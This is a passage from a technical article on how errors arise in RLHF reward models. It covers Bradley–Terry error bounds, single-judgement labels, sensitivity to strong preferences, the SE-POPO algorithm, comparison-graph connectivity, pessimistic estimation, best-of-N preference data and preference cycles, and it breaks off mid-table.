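The error in the lopsided pair may be harmless on its own. With β = 1 and two answers that were equally likely under the reference policy, the final policy gives the bad answer only about once in 3,000 replies under the true reward and once in 160,000 under the learned one. But the error can matter when there is a second good answer. Suppose this answer's reward is 9 above the bad answer's under both the true and learned rewards. Its true reward is then 1 above the first good answer's, but its learned reward is 3 below. The policy trained on the learned reward therefore gives the worse of the two good answers 20 times as often as the better one. People comparing the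 two directly would choose the better one 73% of the time, while the learned reward predicts 5%, so a handful of such comparisons would reveal the error.

### From log loss to reward error

Developers usually see the average log loss rather than the error for each pair. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which briefly covers RLHF, splits the log loss of a comparison into a KL divergence and the entropy of the label. The same split works if the true choice probability replaces the single label. The entropy is then the lowest loss any reward can reach, such as the 0.38 for the rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the KL divergence is the excess above it. Below, ε denotes this excess averaged over the compared pairs.

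Pinsker's inequality bounds the squared error in a choice probability by half the KL divergence. The root-mean-square choice error is therefore at most √(ε/2), and we could multiply this by the worst factor to bound the error in the gap.

A more direct argument gives a better result. For a given pair, the expected log loss is lowest when the learned gap equals the true one, and its curvature at any gap is the slope p(1 − p). With F = 2 + e^R + e^(−R), the curvature is at least 1/F everywhere in the allowed range, so a gap that is wrong by d costs at least d²/(2F) in log loss. Hence

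$$\text{typical error in reward gap} \;\le\; \sqrt{2F\varepsilon}$$

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same curvature argument for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The table shows both limits for an excess loss of 0.001.

| Largest gap R | Limit on gap error via choice error | Limit on gap error via curvature |
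|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 67 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 3,600 | 18 |

Bounding the reward error through the choice error gives a looser limit than necessary, because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. An excess log loss of 0.001 allows a choice error of about 2 percentage points in an even comparison, but an error that size near certainty would add much more log loss. Even the better limit grows like exp(R/2). At R = 12 it is almost useless, since two reward gaps between −12 and 12 can't differ by more than 24.

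Both limits assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that all gaps, true and learned, stay within R. Both are averages over the compared pairs, so the learned gap for a rarely compared pair can be far off even when ε is tiny. The excess ε is also hard to observe, because a measured loss of 0.381 could be a floor of 0.38 plus an excess of 0.001, or a floor of 0.36 plus an excess of 0.021. Telling these apart requires several judgements of the same pairs, or a second reward that fits better.

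Theory can limit the error without observing ε, at the price of another assumption. Suppose the true reward is one of N candidates, and developers choose the candidate with the lowest log loss on n independent comparisons. A lemma that Chen and colleagues adapt from earlier work then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{average squared choice error} \;\le\; \frac{4\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

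With a million candidates, 100,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the typical choice error is at most 2.6 percentage points. If R is 4, the worst factor turns this into a gap error of at most 1.5. If R is 8, the limit is 77, which is too large to rule anything out. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also uses this method, first limiting the distance between the predicted and true choice probabilities and then converting it with a lemma that depends on the reward range. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives a limit on choice errors for neural networks and concludes from it that developers should have people compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

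Some theory avoids the exponential by assuming a small range of rewards. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the factor never exceeds 5.1 and can be treated as a constant. But under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best possible response then beats the worst only 73% of the time. The guarantee is therefore not very informative about questions where nearly everyone rejects the wrong answer.

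### When people judge each pair only once

Many preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair. If the person chose A over B, the log loss is 0.31 with a learned reward gap of 1, 0.049 with a gap of 3 and 0.007 with a gap of 5. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the usual loss treats each recorded choice as if its probability were 1, which only an infinite gap would produce, and that this affects reward models as well as DPO.

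The gap developers end up with depends on how they train. Gradient descent on this one pair raises the gap at each step by the step size times 1 − p. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, the gap reaches 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000. If developers instead add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared gap and train until the gap stops changing, it settles at 1.6 for λ = 0.1, 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. The person's single choice is the same in every case, so it gives no reason to prefer one of these gaps.

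Fitting many pairs at once can keep a network's reward gaps finite. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a polite answer and a rude one, and people choose the polite answer in 73 of them. A network that scores only politeness gets its lowest loss with a reward gap of about 1, just as if people had judged one pair 100 times with the same split. But a larger network may find other features that distinguish the 27 exceptions. If some weighting of the features ranks the chosen answer first in every pair, doubling all the weights always lowers the loss, and the gaps again grow without limit.

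Developers therefore often stop training when the loss on held-out comparisons stops falling. In some of these comparisons people chose the worse answer, so overconfident predictions raise the loss. Stopping at this point gives the reward gaps a sensible overall scale, but it can't show which of two unanimous preferences is stronger. Repeating the judgements would help only for modest gaps, because when the gap is 8, people choose the worse answer about once in 3,000 comparisons. Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer would provide a different kind of information.

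In DPO, the same problem affects the policy directly. DPO's implicit reward gap is β times a difference in log probability ratios, so an infinite gap means that the rejected answer's probability falls to zero relative to the chosen one's, however large β is. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises the objection, made in the paper that introduced the DPO variant IPO, that DPO overfits nearly unanimous preferences and the KL penalty stops working. IPO instead aims for a fixed difference of 1/(2τ) in the log ratios, where τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by about 148 and then stops. The target is the same whether the chosen answer was slightly better or much better. It also restrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities,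 so both can still drift from their reference values.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a KL penalty when fitting the reward itself and proves that the best predicted probability is then strictly between 0 and 1. The paper presents this as a guarantee against over-optimisation, by which it means choice probabilities drifting towards 1. The guarantee rules out infinite reward gaps, but the finite gaps may still be wrong because their size depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

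### Strong preferences and pairs that nobody compared

Small errors in strong preferences can produce large errors elsewhere, as the example with two good answers showed. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies this effect in general. It considers a dataset that compares response X with Y and Y with Z, but never X with Z. The Bradley–Terry model calculates the missing probability by multiplying the odds from the other two comparisons.

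In the paper's main example, people prefer X to Y 99% of the time and Y to Z 2% of the time, so X and Z are both much better than Y. Two models learn the 2% figure exactly, but one estimates the 99% figure about one percentage point too high and the other about one point too low.

| | X over Y | Y over Z | X over Z | Reward gap, X minus Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 99% | 2% | 67% | 0.70 |
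| First model | 99.99% | 2% | 99.5% | 5.32 |
| Second model | 98.01% | 2% | 50% | 0.01 |

For the first model, the paper gives the probability that X beats Z as 0.96. Its formula gives 0.995, since the odds are 9,999 times 0.0204, or about 204 to 1. The correction slightly strengthens the paper's point. The two models are within two percentage points of each other on every pair in the dataset, but almost 50 points apart on the pair outside it.

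Xu and Kankanhalli measure sensitivity by how fast the missing probability changes with one of the known ones. This is the slope of the sigmoid at the missing pair divided by its slope at the known pair, which is 22 in the example. Sensitivity is high when two large gaps nearly cancel and leave a close comparison. If instead X beat Y 99% of the time and Y beat Z 98% of the time, the gaps would add up, X would beat Z almost always, and errors of a percentage point would hardly change that prediction.

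The example relies on treating the difference between 99.99% and 98.01% as small, although it means the less preferred option is chosen about 1 time in 50 rather than 1 in 10,000. If the dataset contained many judgements of X against Y, log loss would reveal the first model's error quickly, at about 0.036 nats per comparison, or 28 comparisons per nat. The second model's error would take about 330 comparisons per nat. Neither error is visible with a single judgement of each pair, so the sensitivity is most worrying for datasets that have only one.

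Some reward models in use often give such extreme probabilities. Xu and Kankanhalli ran two reward models on 8,552 test pairs from Anthropic's collection of human preferences. In 21% of pairs, NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward assigned a probability of at least 99% to the response that people had chosen. A smaller model from OpenAssistant did so in only 2%.

Their counts also show that very high predicted probabilities can be unreliable. The NVIDIA model gave one of the two responses a probability of roughly 90% or more in 4,916 pairs, and people had chosen the other response in 31% of them. For the OpenAssistant model, the figure was 6%. Noisy labels, or raters whose tastes differed from those of the people behind the training data, may explain part of the NVIDIA model's result. Still, a 99% prediction from such a model is not a reliable estimate that one person in a hundred would disagree.

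They also constructed a case by hand with the NVIDIA model. A user asks about poisoning someone, and one response asks why the user wants to know. Adding a sentence of reluctance to this response lowered its win probability against a long harmful answer only from 99.9% to 98.2%, but that corresponds to a fall of 3.3 in reward. Against a shorter harmful answer, the same addition lowered the probability from 95% to 44%, so the model slightly preferred the harmful answer to a refusal. The case shows that a comparison with a very bad answer can hide a large difference in reward between two nearly identical responses. It can't show how common such reversals are, because it is a single case that the researchers went looking for.

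Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether language models trained on strong preferences behave this way by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons, while the share in which the second beat the third varied from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 points. No comparison paired the first with the third. The formula predicts that the first animal's chance of beating the third will jump from 0 to 84% when the second animal's share of wins over the third rises from 0 to 5%.

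The trained models switched abruptly from one preference to the opposite one after fairly small changes in the data. When the first animal won only 50% of its comparisons with the second, the models' preferences changed more gradually. But some of the jumps occurred where the formula does not predict them, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training may be responsible. The experiment is better evidence that strong preferences make training unstable than that the multiplication of odds explains the instability.

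They conclude that developers must either accept this sensitivity or weaken strong preferences in the data. Weakening them makes the predictions steadier but understates how much worse the very bad answers are. Comparing X with Z avoids this trade-off, at least for that pair.

### Comparing against a better opponent

Choosing which pairs people compare is also the idea behind the algorithm of Chen and colleagues. They study online RLHF, in which developers alternate between training the policy and collecting comparisons of its new responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, had proposed a method for this setting, XPO, that adds a bonus to the DPO loss to encourage unusual responses. Their guarantee limits the shortfall from the best policy to a quantity proportional to

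$$\frac{e^{2R_{\max}}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where T is the number of comparisons and R_max the range of the reward. If the range grows by one unit, keeping the same guarantee takes e⁴, or about 55, times as many comparisons. In a footnote, Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and note that all earlier guarantees share it. Chen and colleagues treat this as a conjecture that no algorithm can avoid the exponential, and they show that one can.

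They trace the exponential to the division by the sigmoid's slope. Like several other methods, XPO compares each new response with one from a fixed reference policy. As training succeeds, the reward gap between the two responses widens, and the sigmoid is nearly flat at large gaps.

The remedy rests on a lemma about an opponent that is not too weak. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the policy's response and y′ the opponent's. If y is at most 1 unit better than y′, then

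$$r(y^*) - r(y) \;\le\; 20\,R_{\max}\,\big[P(y^* \text{ over } y') - P(y \text{ over } y')\big]$$

The condition means that y beats the opponent at most 73% of the time. If y* is far better than the opponent, it wins much more often than that, so the win rates clearly differ. If y* is only a little better, all three responses are close together, where the sigmoid is steep. In both cases, a large loss of reward produces a noticeable difference in win rates. With a range of 12, the factor is 240, compared with about 163,000 from the exponential formula. With a range of 4, it is 80, compared with 57, so the lemma gives a smaller factor only when the range is large.

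At the start of training, nobody has an opponent that good. The algorithm, SE-POPO, builds one in stages:

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. For each comparison, draw a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask a person to choose.
3. Refit the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies that expect to beat the opponent often. The bonus makes the policy try responses that might be good but that the data do not yet settle.
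4. After T rounds, make the resulting policy (a random mixture of those from all the rounds) the new opponent, and start again from step 2.
5. Repeat for about R_max stages and return the last policy.

Each stage makes progress even against a weak opponent. Suppose the best response is 8 units better than the opponent's and so wins 99.97% of the time. A stage that gets within 5 percentage points of this win rate produces a response that wins about 95% of the time, so it is about 3 units better than the opponent's. This response may still be 5 units short of the best, but it becomes the opponent's response in the next stage. The proof needs a gain of only about one unit per stage, so R_max stages are enough to bring the opponent within 1 unit of the best response on nearly all prompts.

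In the preprint, the total number of comparisons grows with the seventh power of R_max, while the XPO guarantee implies growth of e^(4R_max). At R_max = 8, these expressions equal about 2 million and 80 trillion. Both leave out constants and other terms, so they can't be used to estimate how many comparisons people would need to label. The preprint's proof also assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that β is very small. Its main theorem assumes that choice probabilities are weighted sums of known features, though an appendix relaxes this assumption.

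The experiments started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and ran three rounds of training, using another reward model in place of people. The results after the last round were as follows.

| | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Average reward, held-out prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
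| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench score | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO's lead over XPO is very small in the first three rows, where the judge is the same reward model that guided training. Its lead is clearer in the last two rows, which use outside judges, but Chen and colleagues consider such benchmarks a poor guide to how well the algorithm works. More importantly, instead of the staged algorithm in the theorem, they ran a version that draws both responses from the current policy, as their versions of DPO and XPO also do. The table therefore compares bonuses and doesn't test the staged opponents.

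A separate experiment with plain DPO comes closer to testing the theory. One version drew both responses from the current policy, while the other drew one of them from the initial model. After three rounds, their win rates against the initial model were similar, at 91.2% and 89.4%. But between the second and third rounds, average reward rose from −3.35 to −0.02 in the first version and only from −4.09 to −2.63 in the second. (The paper's table swaps the two final averages, but its text and main results support this order.) The final win rates against a weak opponent differed by less than 2 points while the average rewards differed by 2.6, as we would expect from a sigmoid that has flattened out.

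### What remains with a fixed dataset

SE-POPO removes the exponential factor by collecting new comparisons. Developers with a fixed dataset can't do that, and changing the fitting method doesn't replace the missing comparisons. In the earlier example, two good answers are 10 and 12 points above a bad one. If the dataset compares each of them only with the bad answer, it takes about 37,000 comparisons to gain one nat of evidence that the better answer is 12 points above the bad one rather than 10. Three direct comparisons of the two good answers give as much evidence that they are not equally good. A penalty or cap on the reward will give the fitted gap a definite value, but that value comes from the developer's settings.

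A fixed dataset can still be informative over a wide range of rewards if it contains intermediate answers. Suppose five intermediate answers divide a gap of 12 between the worst and best answers into six steps of 2. Estimating the total gap with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,400 comparisons if people compare only neighbouring answers and we add up the six estimated gaps, but 650,000 if they compare the best answer directly with the worst. The factor exp(R) is therefore a worst case for a dataset with a reward range of R. The actual error depends on the reward gaps in the pairs people compared, and on whether comparisons between answers with similar rewards link the answers that matter.

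## Checking that the comparisons cover the outputs that matter

The limits derived so far apply to reward error averaged over the pairs that people compared. Training changes which outputs the system produces, so outputs that were rare in the comparisons can become common in use. A learned reward may then have a nearly perfect log loss and still be wrong about most of what the system produces. This risk depends partly on the comparisons' coverage, which is how well the compared outputs represent those the trained system will produce, and partly on their connectivity, which is how tightly they constrain the rewards of different outputs relative to one another.

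### Rare responses barely affect the loss

If the learned reward gap between two responses is wrong by d, the expected log loss on that comparison rises by at most d²/8, because the curvature of the loss is never more than 1/4. Suppose a response appears in one comparison in 10,000 and its learned reward is 4 too high. The error adds at most 4²/8 = 2 nats to the expected loss on each comparison that includes the response, and at most 0.0002 to the average over all comparisons. In a held-out set of 10,000 comparisons, chance alone typically moves the average loss by about 0.004, which is enough to hide the increase.

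The same error can make the final policy give this response most of the time. Suppose the reference policy gives it once in 10,000 replies, its true reward is −1, and all other responses have a reward of 0. With the error, its learned reward is 3. The optimised policy gives it 0.2% of the time at β = 1, but 94% of the time at β = 0.25, where the policy is worse than the reference policy.

### The comparison graph

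The comparisons between responses to a prompt form a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two that people compared. The more often people compared two responses, the thicker the line. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied how the accuracy of the learned rewards depends on the shape of this graph.

If the comparison graph is in separate pieces, the rewards are not identifiable. Suppose that, for a question about dangerous chemicals, people compare helpful answers with one another and refusals with one another, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. Adding 5 to the reward of every refusal then leaves the reward differences between compared responses unchanged. The data can be enough to rank the responses within each group and still give no evidence about whether the system should refuse.

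A single line between the groups removes this freedom in principle, because reward gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that adding gaps this way relies on a model such as Bradley–Terry. Under weaker assumptions about how people choose, the choice probabilities for some pairs that were not compared directly can remain unknown, even with unlimited comparisons along every line.

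A few comparisons between two groups of responses give only a rough estimate of the offset between the groups' rewards. If the only link is 10 comparisons between two equally good responses, one from each group, the offset has a standard error of 1/√(10 × 0.25), or 0.63, no matter how many comparisons people make within the groups. All refusals share this error, so averaging over them doesn't reduce it.

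The next table shows how much the shape of the graph matters when 100,000 comparisons among 100 responses of similar quality are spread evenly over its lines.

| Which responses people compare | Standard error of the gap, worst pair |
|---|---|
| Every response with every other | 0.06 |
| One central response with each of the others (a star) | 0.09 |
| All pairs within two groups of 50, plus one pair across | 0.33 |
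| Each response with the next in a chain | 0.63 |

Shah and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. With d responses and n comparisons, the total squared error scales as d²/n for the complete graph and the star, but in the worst case it scales at least as d³/n for the chain and the two groups. They also show that comparing each response with only a few others can be enough, as long as no large group is nearly cut off from the rest.

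The chain does badly here because the responses are similar, so comparing its first and last responses directly would be as informative as comparing neighbouring ones. The earlier chain of intermediate answers did well only because its first and last answers were 12 units apart.

### Measuring connectivity for a reward model

Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, so each prompt's graph is a single line. A network still links the prompts, because it scores all responses using the same features. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure of connectivity that takes this into account. In its general form it is

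$$\lambda = \min_{f,\,g}\; \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over compared pairs}}{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over test pairs}}$$

where Δf is the gap that reward f gives a pair, and f and g can be any two rewards the model is able to represent. The test pairs stand for the comparisons the reward has to get right. If they come from the same distribution as the compared pairs, λ is 1. If two rewards agree on every compared pair but disagree on the test pairs, λ is 0.

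Now let f be the learned reward and g the true one, assuming the model can represent both. The average squared gap error on test pairs is then at most 1/λ times the error on compared pairs. Combining this with the earlier limit based on curvature gives

$$\text{typical gap error on test pairs} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2F\varepsilon}{\lambda}}$$

where ε is the excess log loss and F is the same factor as before. With ε = 0.001 and a largest gap of 4, the limit was 0.34 on the compared pairs. If λ is 0.01, it rises to 3.4 on the test pairs. The theorem in the paper has the same form but puts a limit on ε that depends on how flexible the model is and how many comparisons there are. (The paper also considers choices that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.)

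When each of m responses to one prompt has its own separate reward, connectivity depends only on the comparison graph. The graph's Laplacian is the matrix L for which vᵀLv is the average of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over the comparisons. Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero, because adding the same constant to every reward changes no gap. Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity is m times the second smallest eigenvalue. Their original definition, used here, divides by the variance of f − g over test responses, which is half the average in the formula above. Under that definition, the four graphs in the table have connectivities of 2.0, 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0010.

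If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the minimum is over weight vectors w:

$$\lambda = \min_{w}\; \frac{w^\top \Sigma_P\, w}{w^\top \Sigma_Q\, w}$$

Here Σ_P averages the products of feature differences over compared pairs, and Σ_Q does the same over test pairs. Suppose there are two features, caution and length, and the differences in each have an average square of 1. In the compared pairs, the more cautious answer is nearly always longer, with a correlation of 0.99, while in the test pairs the two features are unrelated. A reward that gives length one unit too much weight and caution one unit too little has a typical gap error of √0.02 = 0.14 on the compared pairs and √2 = 1.4 on the test pairs. The connectivity in this example is 0.01.

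This calculation needs the responses but no human judgements, so developers can do it before paying for labels. The test pairs should resemble what the trained policy will produce, so developers need to repeat the check as the policy changes. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using linear rewards as a stand-in for a full network. A more flexible model that includes those linear rewards can't have higher connectivity, so a low value for the linear rewards is a warning about the larger model too.

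### How well connectivity predicts accuracy

Pukdee and colleagues measure success by accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learned reward orders correctly. It orders a pair correctly if its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the size of the true gap, which they call the margin. If the typical error is 0.5, at most a quarter of pairs can have an error of 1 or more. So if 90% of pairs have a margin of at least 1, accuracy is at least 65%. Large margins therefore make pairs easier to order correctly, even though they make the size of the gap harder to estimate.

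They tested this on 16 made-up items, with a small neural network supplying the true reward. In one experiment they varied how often the rejected response was high-scoring (a hard negative) or low-scoring (an easy negative). Connectivity was 3.3 when all rejected responses were equally likely, 0.03 with the easiest negatives and 0.006 with the hardest. Accuracy was poor at both extremes. Low connectivity reliably predicted low accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy.

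The labels "easy" and "hard" are somewhat misleading because keeping the true reward the same throughout meant shifting the chosen responses along with the rejected ones. With the easiest negatives, people would mostly be comparing bad responses with other bad responses, so the result is evidence against collecting comparisons from one end of the quality range, not against comparing good responses with bad ones.

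In another experiment, selecting the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the gaps in true reward were large. It did not help when the gaps were small, because errors could still reverse the order of close pairs.

They also trained linear rewards on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, labelled these pairs, so accuracy here means agreement with that model.

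| Training data | Margin of learned reward | Connectivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP had a smaller margin than the two datasets that emphasise safety but did better, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with a larger margin and lower connectivity than SHP. Four datasets are too few to separate the effects of margin and connectivity from those of other factors, such as label quality.

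Connectivity should be 1 when training and test pairs come from the same distribution, yet training and testing on UltraFeedback gave 0.0009. Connectivity depends on the worst of thousands of feature directions, which is hard to estimate from 10,000 pairs, and UltraFeedback's training and test pairs may also differ in distribution. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for calculating a limit on reward error.

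### When the best-fitting reward picks the wrong response

A response can appear in nearly every comparison and still have a badly wrong learned reward. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao construct an example with four possible responses and two features that matter, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3.

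Responses 1 and 2 share the first feature, so it cancels when people compare them. Only the single comparison with response 3 gives information about that feature's weight. The person has a 27% chance of preferring response 2 in that comparison, although it is worse than response 3. If that happens, the best fit makes that weight as large as the method allows. The table shows the result for 10,000 comparisons.

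| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Pessimistic score relative to 3 | Pessimistic score relative to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 | −2.5 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.4 |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.3 |

A policy that maximizes the learned reward gives response 1, which has a true reward 1.0 lower than response 4. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 don't help, so the expected regret stays above 0.1 however large n is.

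The remedy in the paper is a pessimistic estimate. It considers all the rewards that are reasonably consistent with the data and judges each policy by the least favourable of them. For a single response y, with features φ(y), this amounts to subtracting a penalty from its estimated advantage over a reference point v:

$$\hat r(y) - \hat r(v) - c\,\sqrt{\frac{(\phi(y)-\phi(v))^\top\, \Sigma_P^{-1}\, (\phi(y)-\phi(v))}{n}}$$

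The constant c sets the level of caution. The table uses c = 4, or about two standard errors. The penalty relative to response 3 is 0.04 for response 4 and 4 for responses 1 and 2, so the pessimistic policy chooses response 4, the best one.

With high probability, the regret of this policy is at most twice the penalty on the best policy. So the comparisons must connect the best policy to the reference point well enough, but they don't have to cover every other policy. If they don't cover the best policy, the guarantee still holds for regret measured against any policy they do cover. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under this coverage condition, no method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor.

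The results depend on the choice of reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common set of features in the data. Here that is response 2, which appears in every comparison. With response 2 as the reference, the policy chooses response 1, as the last column shows. The penalty on response 4 is then 4 rather than 0.04, so the guarantee is no longer useful. Pessimism keeps the policy close to whatever the developer treats as safe, and the developer can't tell from this data whether that choice was right.

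The exact method isn't practical for a large network. Zhu and colleagues see the usual KL penalty as a substitute, but it is a rough one because it depends on how much more often the policy gives a response than the reference policy does, not on how uncertain that response's reward is. In the example with the rare response, the penalty at β = 0.25 didn't stop the bad response from dominating the policy's output.

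### Choosing which pairs to label

More comparisons in the right place would solve the problem with the four responses directly. Zhu and colleagues suggest labelling the pair whose feature difference the existing data cover worst, which means the pair with the largest value of

$$(\phi(y)-\phi(y'))^\top\, \Sigma_P^{-1}\, (\phi(y)-\phi(y'))$$

This selects pairs that compare response 1 or 2 with response 3 or 4. If 25 people compared response 2 with response 3, the chance of a majority preferring the worse one would be under 1%.

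The rule can use labels on features that make no difference to the policy, and it treats close comparisons and ones with an obvious winner as equally informative. The connectivity calculation helps with the first problem because the weight vector w at the minimum shows which error matters for the test pairs but barely affects the compared pairs. In the example with caution and length, it points to pairs in which the two features conflict. For the second problem, developers can weight each comparison by p(1 − p), estimating p from the current learned reward.

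### Best-of-N data

A common way to build preference data is to sample N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with a rejected response from the same batch, either the worst or a random one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies how this affects the learned reward, assuming that the judge never makes a mistake.

Their cleanest result is for a rejected response sampled independently of the batch. The best Bradley–Terry fit is then, up to a constant for each prompt,

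$$r(y) = \log \frac{\text{chance that } y \text{ is the best of } N}{\text{chance of sampling } y}$$

This reward ranks all responses correctly, but the size of its gaps depends only on N and on how often the model produces each response. For example, the reference policy answers the presidency question with A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%. The true reward gap is 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C.

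| N | Fitted gap, A minus B | Fitted gap, B minus C | Share of pairs that compare B with C, independent rejection | Share of pairs that compare A with B, worst rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 39% | 19% |
| 8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 3.9 | 8.0 | 1.8% | 0.0015% |

If A's true reward were 100 instead of 3, every number in the table would be the same, so developers who use such data can't treat a large learned gap as a sign that people care strongly about the difference. When the rejected response comes from the same batch, the better response always wins, so the fit has no finite solution unless the rewards are limited.

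The last two columns show how the graph shrinks. With independent rejection, A is almost always the chosen response when N is large, so the graph approaches a star centred on A. When the worst response is rejected, nearly every pair compares A with C, and the graph approaches a single edge between them. B is then almost unconnected, although a good policy may need to tell A from B.

The single line is a much more serious problem than the star. Shah and colleagues found that an evenly weighted star is nearly as good as a complete graph. Pukdee and colleagues' upper bound on the star's connectivity includes a term that doesn't shrink with N, so it doesn't prove that the connectivity vanishes. But if the star is centred on the best response, the fitted reward gaps widen into the flat part of the sigmoid as N grows, and the comparisons reveal less about how the other responses differ.

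Larger N therefore widens margins but reduces connectivity, and the best choice depends on the amount of data. In simulations with 16 items, larger N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. On UltraFeedback, with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, larger N helped with small datasets, but smaller N never overtook it. Using 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses.

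Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce, but a large N saves labelling effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they perhaps can with images. The paper counts log₂ N pairwise comparisons for each choice, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The number of comparisons is N − 1, or 15 when N is 16. At that rate, the 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 human judgements, compared with 8,192 for the larger dataset.

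Developers can also change which responses they sample. The fitted gap between two responses grows faster with N when the model often produces responses of intermediate quality. For safety data, the paper recommends sampling many mediocre answers, which lie between harmful and acceptable ones. In a test with 512 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most, while sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On school mathematics problems, sampling more high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy, probably because it left fewer responses between plausible wrong answers and correct ones.

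Changing how responses are sampled doesn't restore comparisons that the selection rule leaves out. A developer who has already generated 16 responses per prompt can add some of the missing comparisons by asking people to compare the best response with the runner-up. This requires more labels but no new responses.

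## Checking whether people choose as the model assumes

The limits in the last two sections mostly assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Testing this takes at least three responses, with each pair compared, because the formula requires the odds of X over Y times the odds of Y over Z to equal the odds of X over Z. If people's choices break this rule, no reward can reproduce them under the formula, and the fitted reward is a compromise that depends on which pairs people compared.

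### What fitting returns when no reward fits

In the paper that introduced their measure of connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the log loss equals a fixed lower bound plus an average KL divergence, even when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to people's choices in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. The divergence can reach zero if the formula holds, but otherwise some of it remains even with unlimited data.

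The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives one condition for each response i:

$$\sum_{j} w_{ij}\,\big[\sigma(r_i - r_j) - p_{ij}\big] = 0$$

Here w is the share of comparisons that pair i with j, and p is the chance that i wins. The fitted reward predicts the right total number of wins for each response, but it may still be wrong about every individual pair.

A preference cycle shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose reply X is more accurate and shorter than Y, Y is more accurate and warmer than Z, and Z is warmer and shorter than X. People who favour whichever reply is better on two of the three qualities will then tend to prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Let each preference hold 70% of the time. The table gives the best-fitting rewards for four ways of dividing up the comparisons, with the lowest reward set to 0.

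| Share of comparisons: X–Y, Y–Z, Z–X | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Reward of Z | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.082 |
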